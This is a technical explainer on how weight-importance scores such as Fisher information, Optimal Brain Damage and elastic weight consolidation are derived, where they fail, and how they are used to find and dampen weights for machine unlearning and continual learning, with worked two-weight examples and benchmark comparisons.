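# Finding and dampening the weights that a task depends on

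## What it means to find and dampen a task's weights

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. A small image classifier has about eleven million of them, and a large language model has billions. Weight-importance methods estimate how much each weight contributes to a given task, data set or behaviour. An edit then shrinks the weights that matter for that target and little else, or sets them to zero. Most of this work belongs to machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The data may include records that a person has a legal right to have deleted, books that a publisher doesn't want the model to reproduce, or dangerous material. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks make the same kind of edit to learn which weights help produce a behaviour. If shrinking or zeroing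 a small group of weights makes the behaviour disappear, those weights play some part in producing it.

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The gradient lists how fast the loss would change with a slight change to each weight, and training repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most importance scores reuse this gradient after training. If a tiny change to a weight would greatly change the loss on a set of examples, the weight is probably important for those examples.

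### The common recipe

The method needs two datasets. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains examples on which the model should perform as before. Each weight $i$ gets an importance score on each set, $I_f(i)$ and $I_r(i)$. The score is usually the diagonal Fisher information, which is roughly the average squared gradient.

Deleting every weight with a forget-set score above zero would certainly remove the target. It would also wreck the model, as Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, point out, because most weights have some effect on almost any data and the two sets share many of their important weights. The selection therefore looks at the ratio of the scores. It picks a weight only if

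$$I_f(i) > \alpha \, I_r(i),$$

where the threshold $\alpha$ controls how specialized a weight must be. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10. A weight that scores 0.5 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set has a ratio of 25, so the edit changes it. A weight that scores 5 and 4 stays as it is, although it matters ten times more to the forget set, because the retain set depends on it almost as much.

The last step, dampening, multiplies each selected weight by a factor between 0 and 1, with no further training afterward. A factor of 0 deletes the weight, which is called pruning. The factor can be the same for all selected weights, or it can shrink as the ratio grows, as in Foster and colleagues' selective synaptic dampening.

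This approach assumes that specialized weights exist. Foster and colleagues expect them to because there is evidence that large networks memorize individual training examples. Detecting a person in a photograph should rely on weights that many photographs need, while naming that person may rely on weights that few other photographs use. If knowledge is spread more evenly, no threshold will cleanly separate the specialized weights from the shared ones.

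### Unlearning by further training

Gradient-based unlearning starts from the outputs. The researcher specifies how the model should behave on the forget set and trains it further until it does, leaving the optimizer to settle which weights move. In the notation of Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, most such methods minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r],$$

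a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. The retain loss is typically the ordinary prediction loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent reverses training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set, with no retain term. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set. Ascent can damage the model because the prediction loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple classifier, the steps stay about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, so the weights keep drifting. In their experiments with language models, the models' usefulness soon dropped to zero and their output became gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

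Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as a response to avoid and replaces the forget loss with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a factor that equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so the push fades once an example is gone. SimNPO, the variant of Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer. Their complaint about NPO is that the comparison spends effort on examples that the original model had barely memorized, at the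 expense of the strongly memorized ones.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the intermediate values a network computes between input and output. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines RMU as training that pushes the activations on forget-set tokens toward one fixed random vector and keeps those on retain-set tokens near their original values.

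None of these objectives singles out individual weights, but a researcher can add a mask, which is a list of the weights that training may change. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines several of these combined methods, which score parts of the network for relevance and then apply gradient-based unlearning only to the highest-scoring parts. This lets researchers test the choice of weights separately from the way of changing them.

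### Importance, selective removal and storage

Someone who reports finding a task's weights may be making any of three claims. The weakest is importance, which means that changing these weights changes performance on the target task. Selective removal adds that editing them removes the model's ability to do the task with less damage to its other abilities than editing other weights would. The third claim is storage, which means that the network keeps the knowledge in those weights, so removing them also removes the knowledge from the model.

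A component can be important to a task without storing it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors in their reconstruction. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed.

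Suppose Donkey Kong is the forget set and the other two games are the retain set. A transistor that only Donkey Kong depends on would get a perfect importance score, and removing it would look selective because both retained games would still run. But the processor reads the game's instructions from memory, and the transistor only does some small generic job, such as part of an addition. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games. Two games are too few to show what else depends on that transistor, and a retain set of text or images can have the same problem.

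Language models offer a closer parallel. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the components that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, from later components that extract the answer for output. Any test based on the model's output would rate both as important. The paper's hypothesis is that an edit to the extraction components can make the fact appear removed while leaving it in the model's internal activations, where an attacker may find another way to get it out.

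Evidence that an edit selectively removes a task has to include comparison edits elsewhere in the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects to the practice, in the localization literature, of editing a component thought to be responsible for a behaviour and treating the resulting change as confirmation of the location. A successful edit doesn't show that the change had to be made there, or that another location wouldn't have worked better. The natural control is to edit an equal number of randomly chosen components. When *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) applied this control to 16 attention heads thought to govern truthful answers, the best possible interventions on 16 random heads often worked just as well.

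Storage is the hardest of the three to establish. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that checking whether a second importance method selects the same weights is circular, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. They instead choose the weights first and then train the knowledge into them, which yields an oracle mask. Lee and colleagues had used a similar design and found that unlearning confined to the known location did no better than unlearning confined to a random one. So even a correct claim about where knowledge is stored does not guarantee that it can be removed selectively.

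### What counts as success

The simplest measures are forget accuracy and retain accuracy, the model's scores on the two sets after the edit. High retain accuracy is good. The usual standard for forget accuracy is the score of the retrained model, one trained from scratch without the forget set, and this score is often well above zero.

A retrained network's accuracy on the forget set depends on which data was deleted. Foster and colleagues retrained an image classifier without several different forget sets. When the forget set was a whole class, such as all images labeled "rocket", the retrained network scored 0% on it because the label no longer appeared in the training data. When rockets were only part of a broader vehicle class, it scored about 11% on them. It scored 91% on images of the sea, which were also part of a broader class, and 94% on 100 images drawn at random. It had learned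 enough from the other training images to classify most of these correctly. An edit that reduced accuracy on the random images to zero would therefore cause errors that deleting them from the training data would not.

Such errors can reveal the deletion. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from Chundawat and colleagues, in which a model that classifies other aircraft well labels a Boeing as a mushroom. Nobody would expect that mistake from a model that had simply never seen the picture, so an attacker can infer that someone tampered with the model. The literature calls this the Streisand effect, a term for attempts to hide something that draw attention to it.

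The ranking of methods can depend heavily on the standard used to judge them. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. On their forgetting score, where higher means less remaining knowledge, GradDiff reached 0.97 and the retrained model 0.31. GradDiff ranked first when they averaged only forgetting and general usefulness, but last when they added a privacy score that rewards similarity to the retrained model.

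Work on dangerous knowledge uses a somewhat different standard, which is to lower accuracy on questions about that knowledge while preserving general ability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) provides multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and computer weapons for this purpose. Here too, zero is the wrong target, because guessing among four options scores 25%, and a model that scores far below that must still be distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

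Membership inference measures privacy more directly. Models tend to perform better on their training data than on new data, and the test uses such differences to guess whether an example was in the training set. Some researchers report the share of forget-set examples that the test labels as training data. Others report how well it separates the forget set from comparable unseen data, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The first measure is hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. In the random-image experiment of Foster and colleagues, the test labelled 74% of the deleted images as training data even for a network retrained without them. One rival unlearning method lowered the figure to 25%, which looks like better privacy but differs conspicuously from the retrained network's result.

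For text, extraction strength measures how much of a memorized answer the model can complete by itself. The tester supplies the question and the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and looks for the smallest $k$ after which the model produces the remainder exactly. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k_{\min}}{n}.$$

If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. Unlearning should make this value low on the forget set and keep it high on the retain set. Forgetting and damage usually grow together as unlearning proceeds, so Lee and colleagues plot both over the whole run and compare the areas under the curves. That way, the result doesn't depend on a lucky stopping point.

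A recovery test changes the edited model slightly and checks whether the supposedly removed knowledge returns. The change can be quantization, which compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, or brief training on unrelated data. Neither uses the forget set, so if the answers come back, the edit had only suppressed them. Some researchers train on the forget set itself, which teaches the material again, so they measure how fast the model relearns it. Dorna and colleagues give the edited model and the retrained model the same extra training. If the edited model recovers faster, it probably retained some of the knowledge.

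The measures vary in reliability. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small language models with the TOFU forget-set facts and 30 without, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Extraction strength reached 0.92, and four membership tests scored between 0.81 and 0.93. A second scale tested whether a measure's good result for an unlearned model survives quantization, a form of compression, with 1 meaning that it does. Extraction strength scored 0.95 on this scale, but the membership tests scored only between 0.48 and 0.61, so a good membership result may disappear when the model is compressed. These figures come from one benchmark and one model with a billion weights. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of check to models that process images as well as text, examining whether common measures can distinguish real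 removal from superficial suppression.

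## How importance scores are derived and where they fail

The direct way to measure a weight's importance is to set that weight alone to zero and record how much the loss rises. Doing this for every weight in a million-weight network would take a million passes over the data, and testing every pair would take half a trillion. Importance scores instead use derivatives to predict how much the loss would rise. Most are related to one formula and differ in which of its terms they keep.

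The formula is the Taylor expansion of the loss. If an edit changes each weight $w_i$ by an amount $\delta_i$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$. The second derivatives $h_{ij}$ measure curvature: $h_{ii}$ is how fast the gradient for weight $i$ changes as that weight moves, and $h_{ij}$ is how fast it changes as weight $j$ moves. Together they form the Hessian matrix. The dots stand for higher derivatives, which matter more as the changes get larger. Deleting weight $i$ alone means $\delta_i = -w_i$, so

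$$\Delta L_i \approx -g_i w_i + \tfrac12 h_{ii} w_i^2.$$

The terms are easy to check in a model with two weights. Its output is $w_1 + w_2$, its only training target is 1, and its loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. Suppose training ended at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The output is then 1, so the loss and both gradients are zero. Every second derivative equals 1, including the mixed one, because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Any other pair that adds up to 1 would fit equally well, and large networks have many more combinations of weights that fit their training data equally well.

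### Half the curvature times the squared weight

The second-order score dates from 1990, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits. It had 2,578 adjustable parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, which they considered too many to work with. They made three approximations. They assumed that deleting several weights costs the sum of the separate deletions, which removes the mixed terms. They assumed that training had converged, which removes the gradient term. And they assumed that the loss is nearly quadratic, which removes the higher terms. That leaves a score for each weight, which they call its saliency:

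$$s_i = \tfrac12 h_{ii} w_i^2.$$

Computing the diagonal second derivatives takes about as much work as computing a gradient. The procedure then deletes some of the lowest-scoring weights, retrains the network and repeats.

In the two-weight model, the scores are 2 for $w_1$ and 0.5 for $w_2$, and each equals the loss from deleting that weight alone. Without $w_1$, the output is −1, which misses the target by 2 and gives a loss of 2. Without $w_2$, the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5. The scores add up to a predicted loss of 2.5 for deleting both weights, but the output is then 0 and the true loss is only 0.5. The difference is the mixed term, $h_{12}\delta_1\delta_2 = 1 \times (-2) \times 1 = -2$. The two weights were partly cancelling each other, so deleting both does less harm than deleting $w_1$ alone. The sum can also underestimate the loss. If training had ended with both weights at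 0.5, each score would be 0.125, for a predicted total of 0.25, but the true loss from deleting both would still be 0.5.

Le Cun and colleagues deleted more and more weights from the digit network and compared the predicted loss with the actual loss. The two agreed up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the network, and then diverged. The researchers attribute this to the mixed terms, which become disproportionately important as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which grow once larger weights are deleted. Deleting by saliency still raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same chart. With retraining, they could remove about 60% of the weights with almost no change in performance.

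### Letting the other weights adjust

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the whole Hessian. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and at the same time moves all the others to wherever they best compensate. Minimizing the quadratic part of the Taylor expansion, subject to weight $q$ ending at zero, gives both the adjustment and the remaining cost:

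$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian and $e_q$ is a vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. If the Hessian is diagonal, the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage.

The Hessian of the two-weight model has no inverse, because the loss is flat along the line where the weights add up to 1. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a tiny constant to the diagonal. As that constant shrinks, the score of each weight goes to zero. Deleting $w_1$ does not raise the loss if $w_2$ moves from −1 to 1, since the output is still 1. So $w_1$ scores 2 by one method and 0 by the other. Both scores are correct, because the model needs $w_1$ as things stand but could do without it after a small change elsewhere. Both also matter to someone who deletes $w_1$ to remove a behaviour,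 because the score of 0 means that the behaviour may be easy to restore.

Ignoring interactions can also lead to deleting the wrong weight. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score, left a network that could not learn XOR even with retraining. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deleted a third weight, adjusted the rest, and kept the error at zero. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. On three small logic benchmarks, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 at the same accuracy.

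The full Hessian is hard to use because it is so large. For an image classifier with eleven million weights, it has about 120 trillion entries. Unlearning methods therefore tend to use diagonal scores, although Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined.

### Weight times gradient

The first-order score keeps the term that Optimal Brain Damage drops. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, attach a switch $c_j$ to each connection, so that the network uses $c_j w_j$ in place of $w_j$. A switch at 1 leaves the weight alone and a switch at 0 deletes it. They then measure how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move away from 1. By the chain rule this is the weight times its gradient, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the score in that form:

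$$s_j = \left|\,w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the score for every weight at once.

In the Taylor formula, deleting a weight changes the loss by about $-g_j w_j$. A positive value suggests that the deletion will hurt and a negative value that it will help, but taking the absolute value discards this distinction. Pruning methods from around 1990 used signed criteria and removed the weights whose deletion seemed to do the least damage. In SNIP, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr prune an untrained network that will be trained afterward, so its current loss matters little. They keep any connection that strongly affects the loss in either direction, so that training can use it. In a finished model, however, an unsigned score on the forget set can select weights whose removal would improve performance on that set, which is the opposite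 of the intention.

Both versions have problems after training. At $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$ the gradient is zero, so each weight's first-order score is zero, although deleting either one raises the loss substantially. Slightly off the minimum, at $w_1 = 2.1$, the output is 1.1, the loss is 0.005 and both gradients are 0.1. The signed prediction is that deleting $w_1$ lowers the loss by 0.21, which is impossible because the loss cannot fall below zero. The deletion actually raises it to 2. The unsigned scores are 0.21 and 0.1, which rank the two weights correctly.

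A forget set is only part of the training data, so its average gradient may not be zero when training ends. But if the forget and retain sets together make up the training data and training has reached an exact minimum, their summed gradients cancel at every weight. The two average gradients then have opposite signs, and their sizes differ by a factor that depends only on the sizes of the sets. The ratio of unsigned first-order scores is therefore the same for every weight and cannot be used to rank them. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, so the ratio does vary between weights, but some of that variation is noise. Squaring each example's gradient before averaging, as the scores from continual learning do, avoids this cancellation.

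### Elastic weight consolidation and the Fisher penalty

Continual learning tries to train one network on a series of tasks without ruining its performance on the earlier ones. Ordinary training on task B overwrites weights that task A needs, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The problem is nearly the reverse of unlearning, because the important weights are the ones to protect. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which ties each weight to its old value with a spring. The stiffness of the spring depends on how much the weight mattered for task A. Training on task B minimizes

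$$L_B + \tfrac12\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-a_i)^2,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after task A, $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts, and $F_i$ is the diagonal Fisher information.

The penalty has a Bayesian justification. The data from task A give a probability distribution over the weights, which is narrow for weights that the data constrain tightly and wide for the rest. This distribution becomes the starting assumption for task B. It can't be computed exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centered on the task A weights. They treat the weights as independent and use the Fisher information to set the width of the curve for each one. The penalty is quadratic because the logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic.

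The diagonal Fisher information is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[s_i(x,y)^2\big], \qquad s_i(x,y)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ for input $x$. The inner average runs over answers drawn from these predictions, whatever the label in the data may be. Near a minimum this approximates the second derivative of the loss, yet it requires only first derivatives and can never be negative.

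The squared loss of the two-weight model corresponds to a model that predicts a bell curve of variance 1 centered on $w_1+w_2$. For an answer $y$ drawn from this curve, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to either weight is $y-(w_1+w_2)$, the distance of $y$ from the center. The average square of this distance is 1, so both weights have a Fisher score of 1, the same as their second derivatives.

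Unlike the Optimal Brain Damage score, this score has no factor of $w_i^2$. It measures the effect of moving each weight by the same small amount, whereas deletion moves a large weight further than a small one. The omission doesn't affect the selection rule that compares forget and retain scores, because the same $w_i^2$ would appear on both sides and cancel. The rule can therefore select a weight so close to zero that deleting it has almost no effect.

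Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the network's performance on task A but kept it from learning task B properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which scales each weight's penalty by its Fisher information, let the network learn task B while retaining task A. On ten Atari games in sequence, ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one game. EWC produced agents that could play several, though they scored below ten separately trained networks.

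One experiment tested Fisher scores by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low scores did less damage than equal noise on all weights, which supports the ranking. The researchers then restricted the noise to directions that, according to the Fisher information, should not change the output at all. This did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. The researchers concluded that their estimate was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. Unlearning carries the same risk, because a falsely low score on the data to be retained makes a shared weight look safe to change.

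Treating weights as independent also causes error. With $\lambda = 1$, moving the two weights from (2, −1) to either (1, 0) or (3, 0) gives a penalty of 1, even though the first move leaves their sum and the loss unchanged and the second raises the loss to 2.

### Scores from the training path and from the output

Synaptic Intelligence collects its score while the network trains. At every step, a weight's gradient times its movement is approximately that weight's share of the change in loss. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, add up these shares along the whole path, and then divide by the square of the distance the weight travelled:

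$$\omega_i = -\int g_i(t)\,\theta_i'(t)\,dt, \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\Delta_i)^2+\xi},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the total movement and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The $\omega_i$ add up to the total fall in the loss.

Suppose the two-weight model starts at (1, −2), where its output is −1 and its loss is 2. Gradient descent in very small steps moves both weights up by 1, to (2, −1). Each weight accounts for half of the fall in loss, or 1, and dividing that by the square of the weight's movement gives a score of 1. The score matches the curvature, even though the gradient at the end point is zero. Zenke and colleagues prove that the path integral tracks the Hessian in this way for some quadratic losses. For other losses the curvature changes along the path, and they expect no simple relationship.

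The score requires a record of the training run, which someone who receives a finished model usually doesn't have. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that the score can also be too low in networks that start from pretrained weights, because a weight that was already useful may barely move in further training.

Their own method, Memory Aware Synapses, leaves the loss out. It measures how strongly the output $F(x;\theta)$ reacts to each weight, averaged over $N$ inputs:

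$$\Omega_i = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert F(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

Taking the squared length of the output vector reduces it to a single number, so one backward pass per input is enough. The method needs no labels, and it still gives a score for a perfectly fitted example, because the output can be sensitive to a weight even where the loss is flat. In the two-weight model, the squared output is $(w_1+w_2)^2$, whose derivative with respect to each weight is 2 when the output is 1. If the target and the output were 0, however, the derivative would also be 0, even though the output would be just as sensitive to the weights.

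The scores for the same two weights now look like this:

| Score | $w_1 = 2$ | $w_2 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | 2 | 0.5 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0 | 0 |
| SNIP (weight times gradient) | 0 | 0 |
| True Fisher, diagonal | 1 | 1 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 1 | 1 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 2 | 2 |

Only Optimal Brain Damage distinguishes the two weights, because it alone predicts a nonzero effect from fully deleting a weight. The last three scores all measure sensitivity to a small change.

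### Benzing's link to Fisher information

The agreement among those three extends beyond this example. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that in practice both Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

Synaptic Intelligence scores a weight by multiplying its gradient by its change at each training step and summing the products. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the computed gradient is the true gradient $g$ plus noise $\sigma$. The weight changes in proportion to this noisy gradient, which makes the product proportional to $(g+\sigma)^2$. The noise therefore never averages out, and its variance adds to the score at every step. Adam, the optimizer in the original experiments, also divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients.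 If noise dominates, the total is roughly proportional to $v/\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{v}$. Researchers commonly use $v$ as a rough estimate of curvature, and hence of the Fisher information.

Benzing tested this by computing the gradient and the weight's movement from independent batches, which removes the bias. The bias was five to six times as large as the rest of the score. If the method works because of the path integral, a version using only the bias should be useless, since it multiplies each movement by pure noise. But on ten scrambled-digit tasks learned in sequence, the bias-only version reached 97.2% average accuracy, the same as the original method, while the unbiased version reached 96.3%. On six image-classification tasks from the CIFAR data sets, the bias-only version scored 75.1%, the original 74.4% and the unbiased version 72.5%.

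The theory also predicts that large batches will hurt Synaptic Intelligence, because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy on the image tasks fell to 70.0%, while a replacement that estimates the square root of the Fisher information directly stayed at 74.4%.

The Memory Aware Synapses score, which is based on the derivative of the squared output, should be roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information when a classifier is confident. One label then dominates the output, so the derivative is nearly proportional to the size of that label's log-probability gradient. The Fisher information averages the square of such gradients, and if the gradients follow a bell curve with a mean close to zero, their average size is proportional to the square root of their average square. Benzing measured correlations of about 0.9 between the score and the square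 root of the Fisher information on the digit tasks and close to 1 on the image tasks. On the image tasks, methods based on the score and on the square root of the Fisher information performed almost identically, at 73.7% and 73.5%, and EWC with the ordinary Fisher information reached 73.1%.

No theory explains why the square root should be the right quantity, as Benzing acknowledges. This hardly matters for selecting weights, because a square root preserves the order of the scores. Requiring $\sqrt{F_f} > \alpha\sqrt{F_r}$ is the same as requiring $F_f > \alpha^2 F_r$, so only the threshold changes. These three methods have separate justifications but largely measure the same thing, which strengthens the objection of Boglioni and colleagues to checking one importance method against another.

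### True and empirical Fisher

Most code for computing Fisher information actually computes the empirical Fisher, which uses the squared gradient for the label in the data instead of averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions. In the two-weight model, the data label and the output are both 1, so the empirical Fisher is $(1-1)^2 = 0$ for both weights, while the true Fisher is 1. EWC with the empirical Fisher would give these weights no protection.

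The two versions agree when the model's predicted distribution matches the data, and the usual defense of using the training labels is that a well-trained model meets this condition. The example meets it only in part. Its average prediction is exactly right, but the bell curve it predicts has variance 1 and its single data point has no spread. If the training answers scattered around 1 with variance 1, the two versions would agree. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that real problems are unlikely to meet the necessary conditions and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, had already judged it considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature.

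In classifiers, the discrepancy grows as the model becomes more confident. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) traces it through the last layer, where the gradient for each class is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, the squared gradient is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

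Both the empirical and the true Fisher shrink as a model grows more confident in a correct answer, but the empirical Fisher shrinks much faster. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions correctly, one with 99% confidence and the other with 60%, and a weight influences both answers equally. Measured at the model's output, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001 for the first question and 0.16 for the second, a factor of 1,600. The true Fisher is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. This comes to 0.0099 and 0.24, a factor of about 24. This is a problem for unlearning because a firmly memorized example contributes almost nothing to the forget-set score. If the model is less sure of the retain set, a weight that serves both sets equally will look as if it belongs to the retain set, and a weight that serves mainly the memorized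 example may escape selection.

Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of the logits (the raw class scores that the model converts to probabilities) when computing importance, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. They also criticize Memory Aware Synapses because, in their analysis, it gives high importance to weights that produce large negative logits. These logits belong to classes with almost no predicted probability, and changing them slightly has little effect on the probabilities.

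Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that the empirical Fisher does measure something exactly. To first order, the average squared change in the loss of each old example after an edit $\delta$ is

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(g_n^\top\delta)^2 = \delta^\top F_{\text{emp}}\,\delta,$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient on example $n$ and $F_{\text{emp}}$ is the full empirical Fisher matrix. So the empirical Fisher is the right tool for finding out which small edits would disturb the current losses. The trouble is that an example with almost no loss has almost no slope either, although a larger edit can still make the model forget it.

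Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the output. If the output of the two-weight model is off by 0.01, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001 and the corrected score is 1. At a perfect fit, the correction becomes zero divided by zero. Wiest's implementation then sets the contribution to zero, so this case remains unsolved. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects, the correction raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

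Noisy data distort the score in a different way. The empirical Fisher for a weight equals the square of its average gradient plus the gradient's variance. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) observe in *Affect and Effect* that a high score can therefore mean that a weight consistently matters, or only that its gradient varies widely between examples. They studied classifiers that infer emotions from recordings of brain activity, which vary greatly within and between people. EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses did not do significantly better on new people than plain sequential training. Those results also reflect how the penalties restrict later learning, so they do not test the scores alone.

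### Van de Ven's comparison

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the score for EWC. The exact version computes a gradient for every possible class of every training example and weights each by the predicted probability. A cheaper version does the same for 500 examples. The sampled version draws one label per example from the model's predictions, which gives the right answer on average, and the empirical version uses the label in the data.

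The batched version adds up the gradients of 128 examples before squaring, which lets opposite gradients cancel. If the two-weight model had two training examples with targets 0 and 2, its best output would still be 1 and the two gradients would be 1 and −1. Averaging their squares gives 1, but squaring their sum gives 0. Popular continual-learning packages use the batched version, so it may be the most common. In van de Ven's account, it probably became common because PyTorch, a widely used programming library, returns only the combined gradient of a batch.

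Each benchmark has five tasks with two classes each. The figures are averages over 30 runs, using the best penalty strength for each version, and the margins are standard errors.

| Version | Digits (Split MNIST) | Photographs (Split CIFAR-10) | Training time, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 84.91% ± 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| Sampled label | 99.12% | 83.77% ± 0.72 | 817 s |
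| Empirical | 99.12% | 83.28% ± 0.77 | 817 s |
| Batched empirical | 99.11% | 83.38% ± 0.66 | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% ± 1.34 | 627 s |

The versions are practically tied on the digits. Van de Ven considers the exact versions substantially better on the photographs, but the evidence is modest. The exact version leads the empirical one by 1.6 points, only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. Every version beats having no penalty by about 14 points.

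On the digits, however, the best penalty strength was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one, so a setting copied from another paper may be badly wrong if the code computes the score differently. The dampening threshold $\alpha$ is safer in one respect: it applies to a ratio, so any factor common to both scores cancels, although errors that depend on how well the model fits each set do not.

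### Large edits

All of these scores come from derivatives, which describe the effect of small changes, but deleting a weight can be a large change. This problem has not appeared so far in the two-weight model because its loss is exactly quadratic. It appears if the output cannot go below zero, as with the units in many networks that replace negative values with 0. The derivatives at (2, −1) stay the same, so $w_1$ still has an Optimal Brain Damage score of 2. But deleting it now gives an output of 0 instead of −1, and the loss is only 0.5. Deleting $w_2$ also gives a loss of 0.5, even though its score is only a quarter of $w_1$'s.

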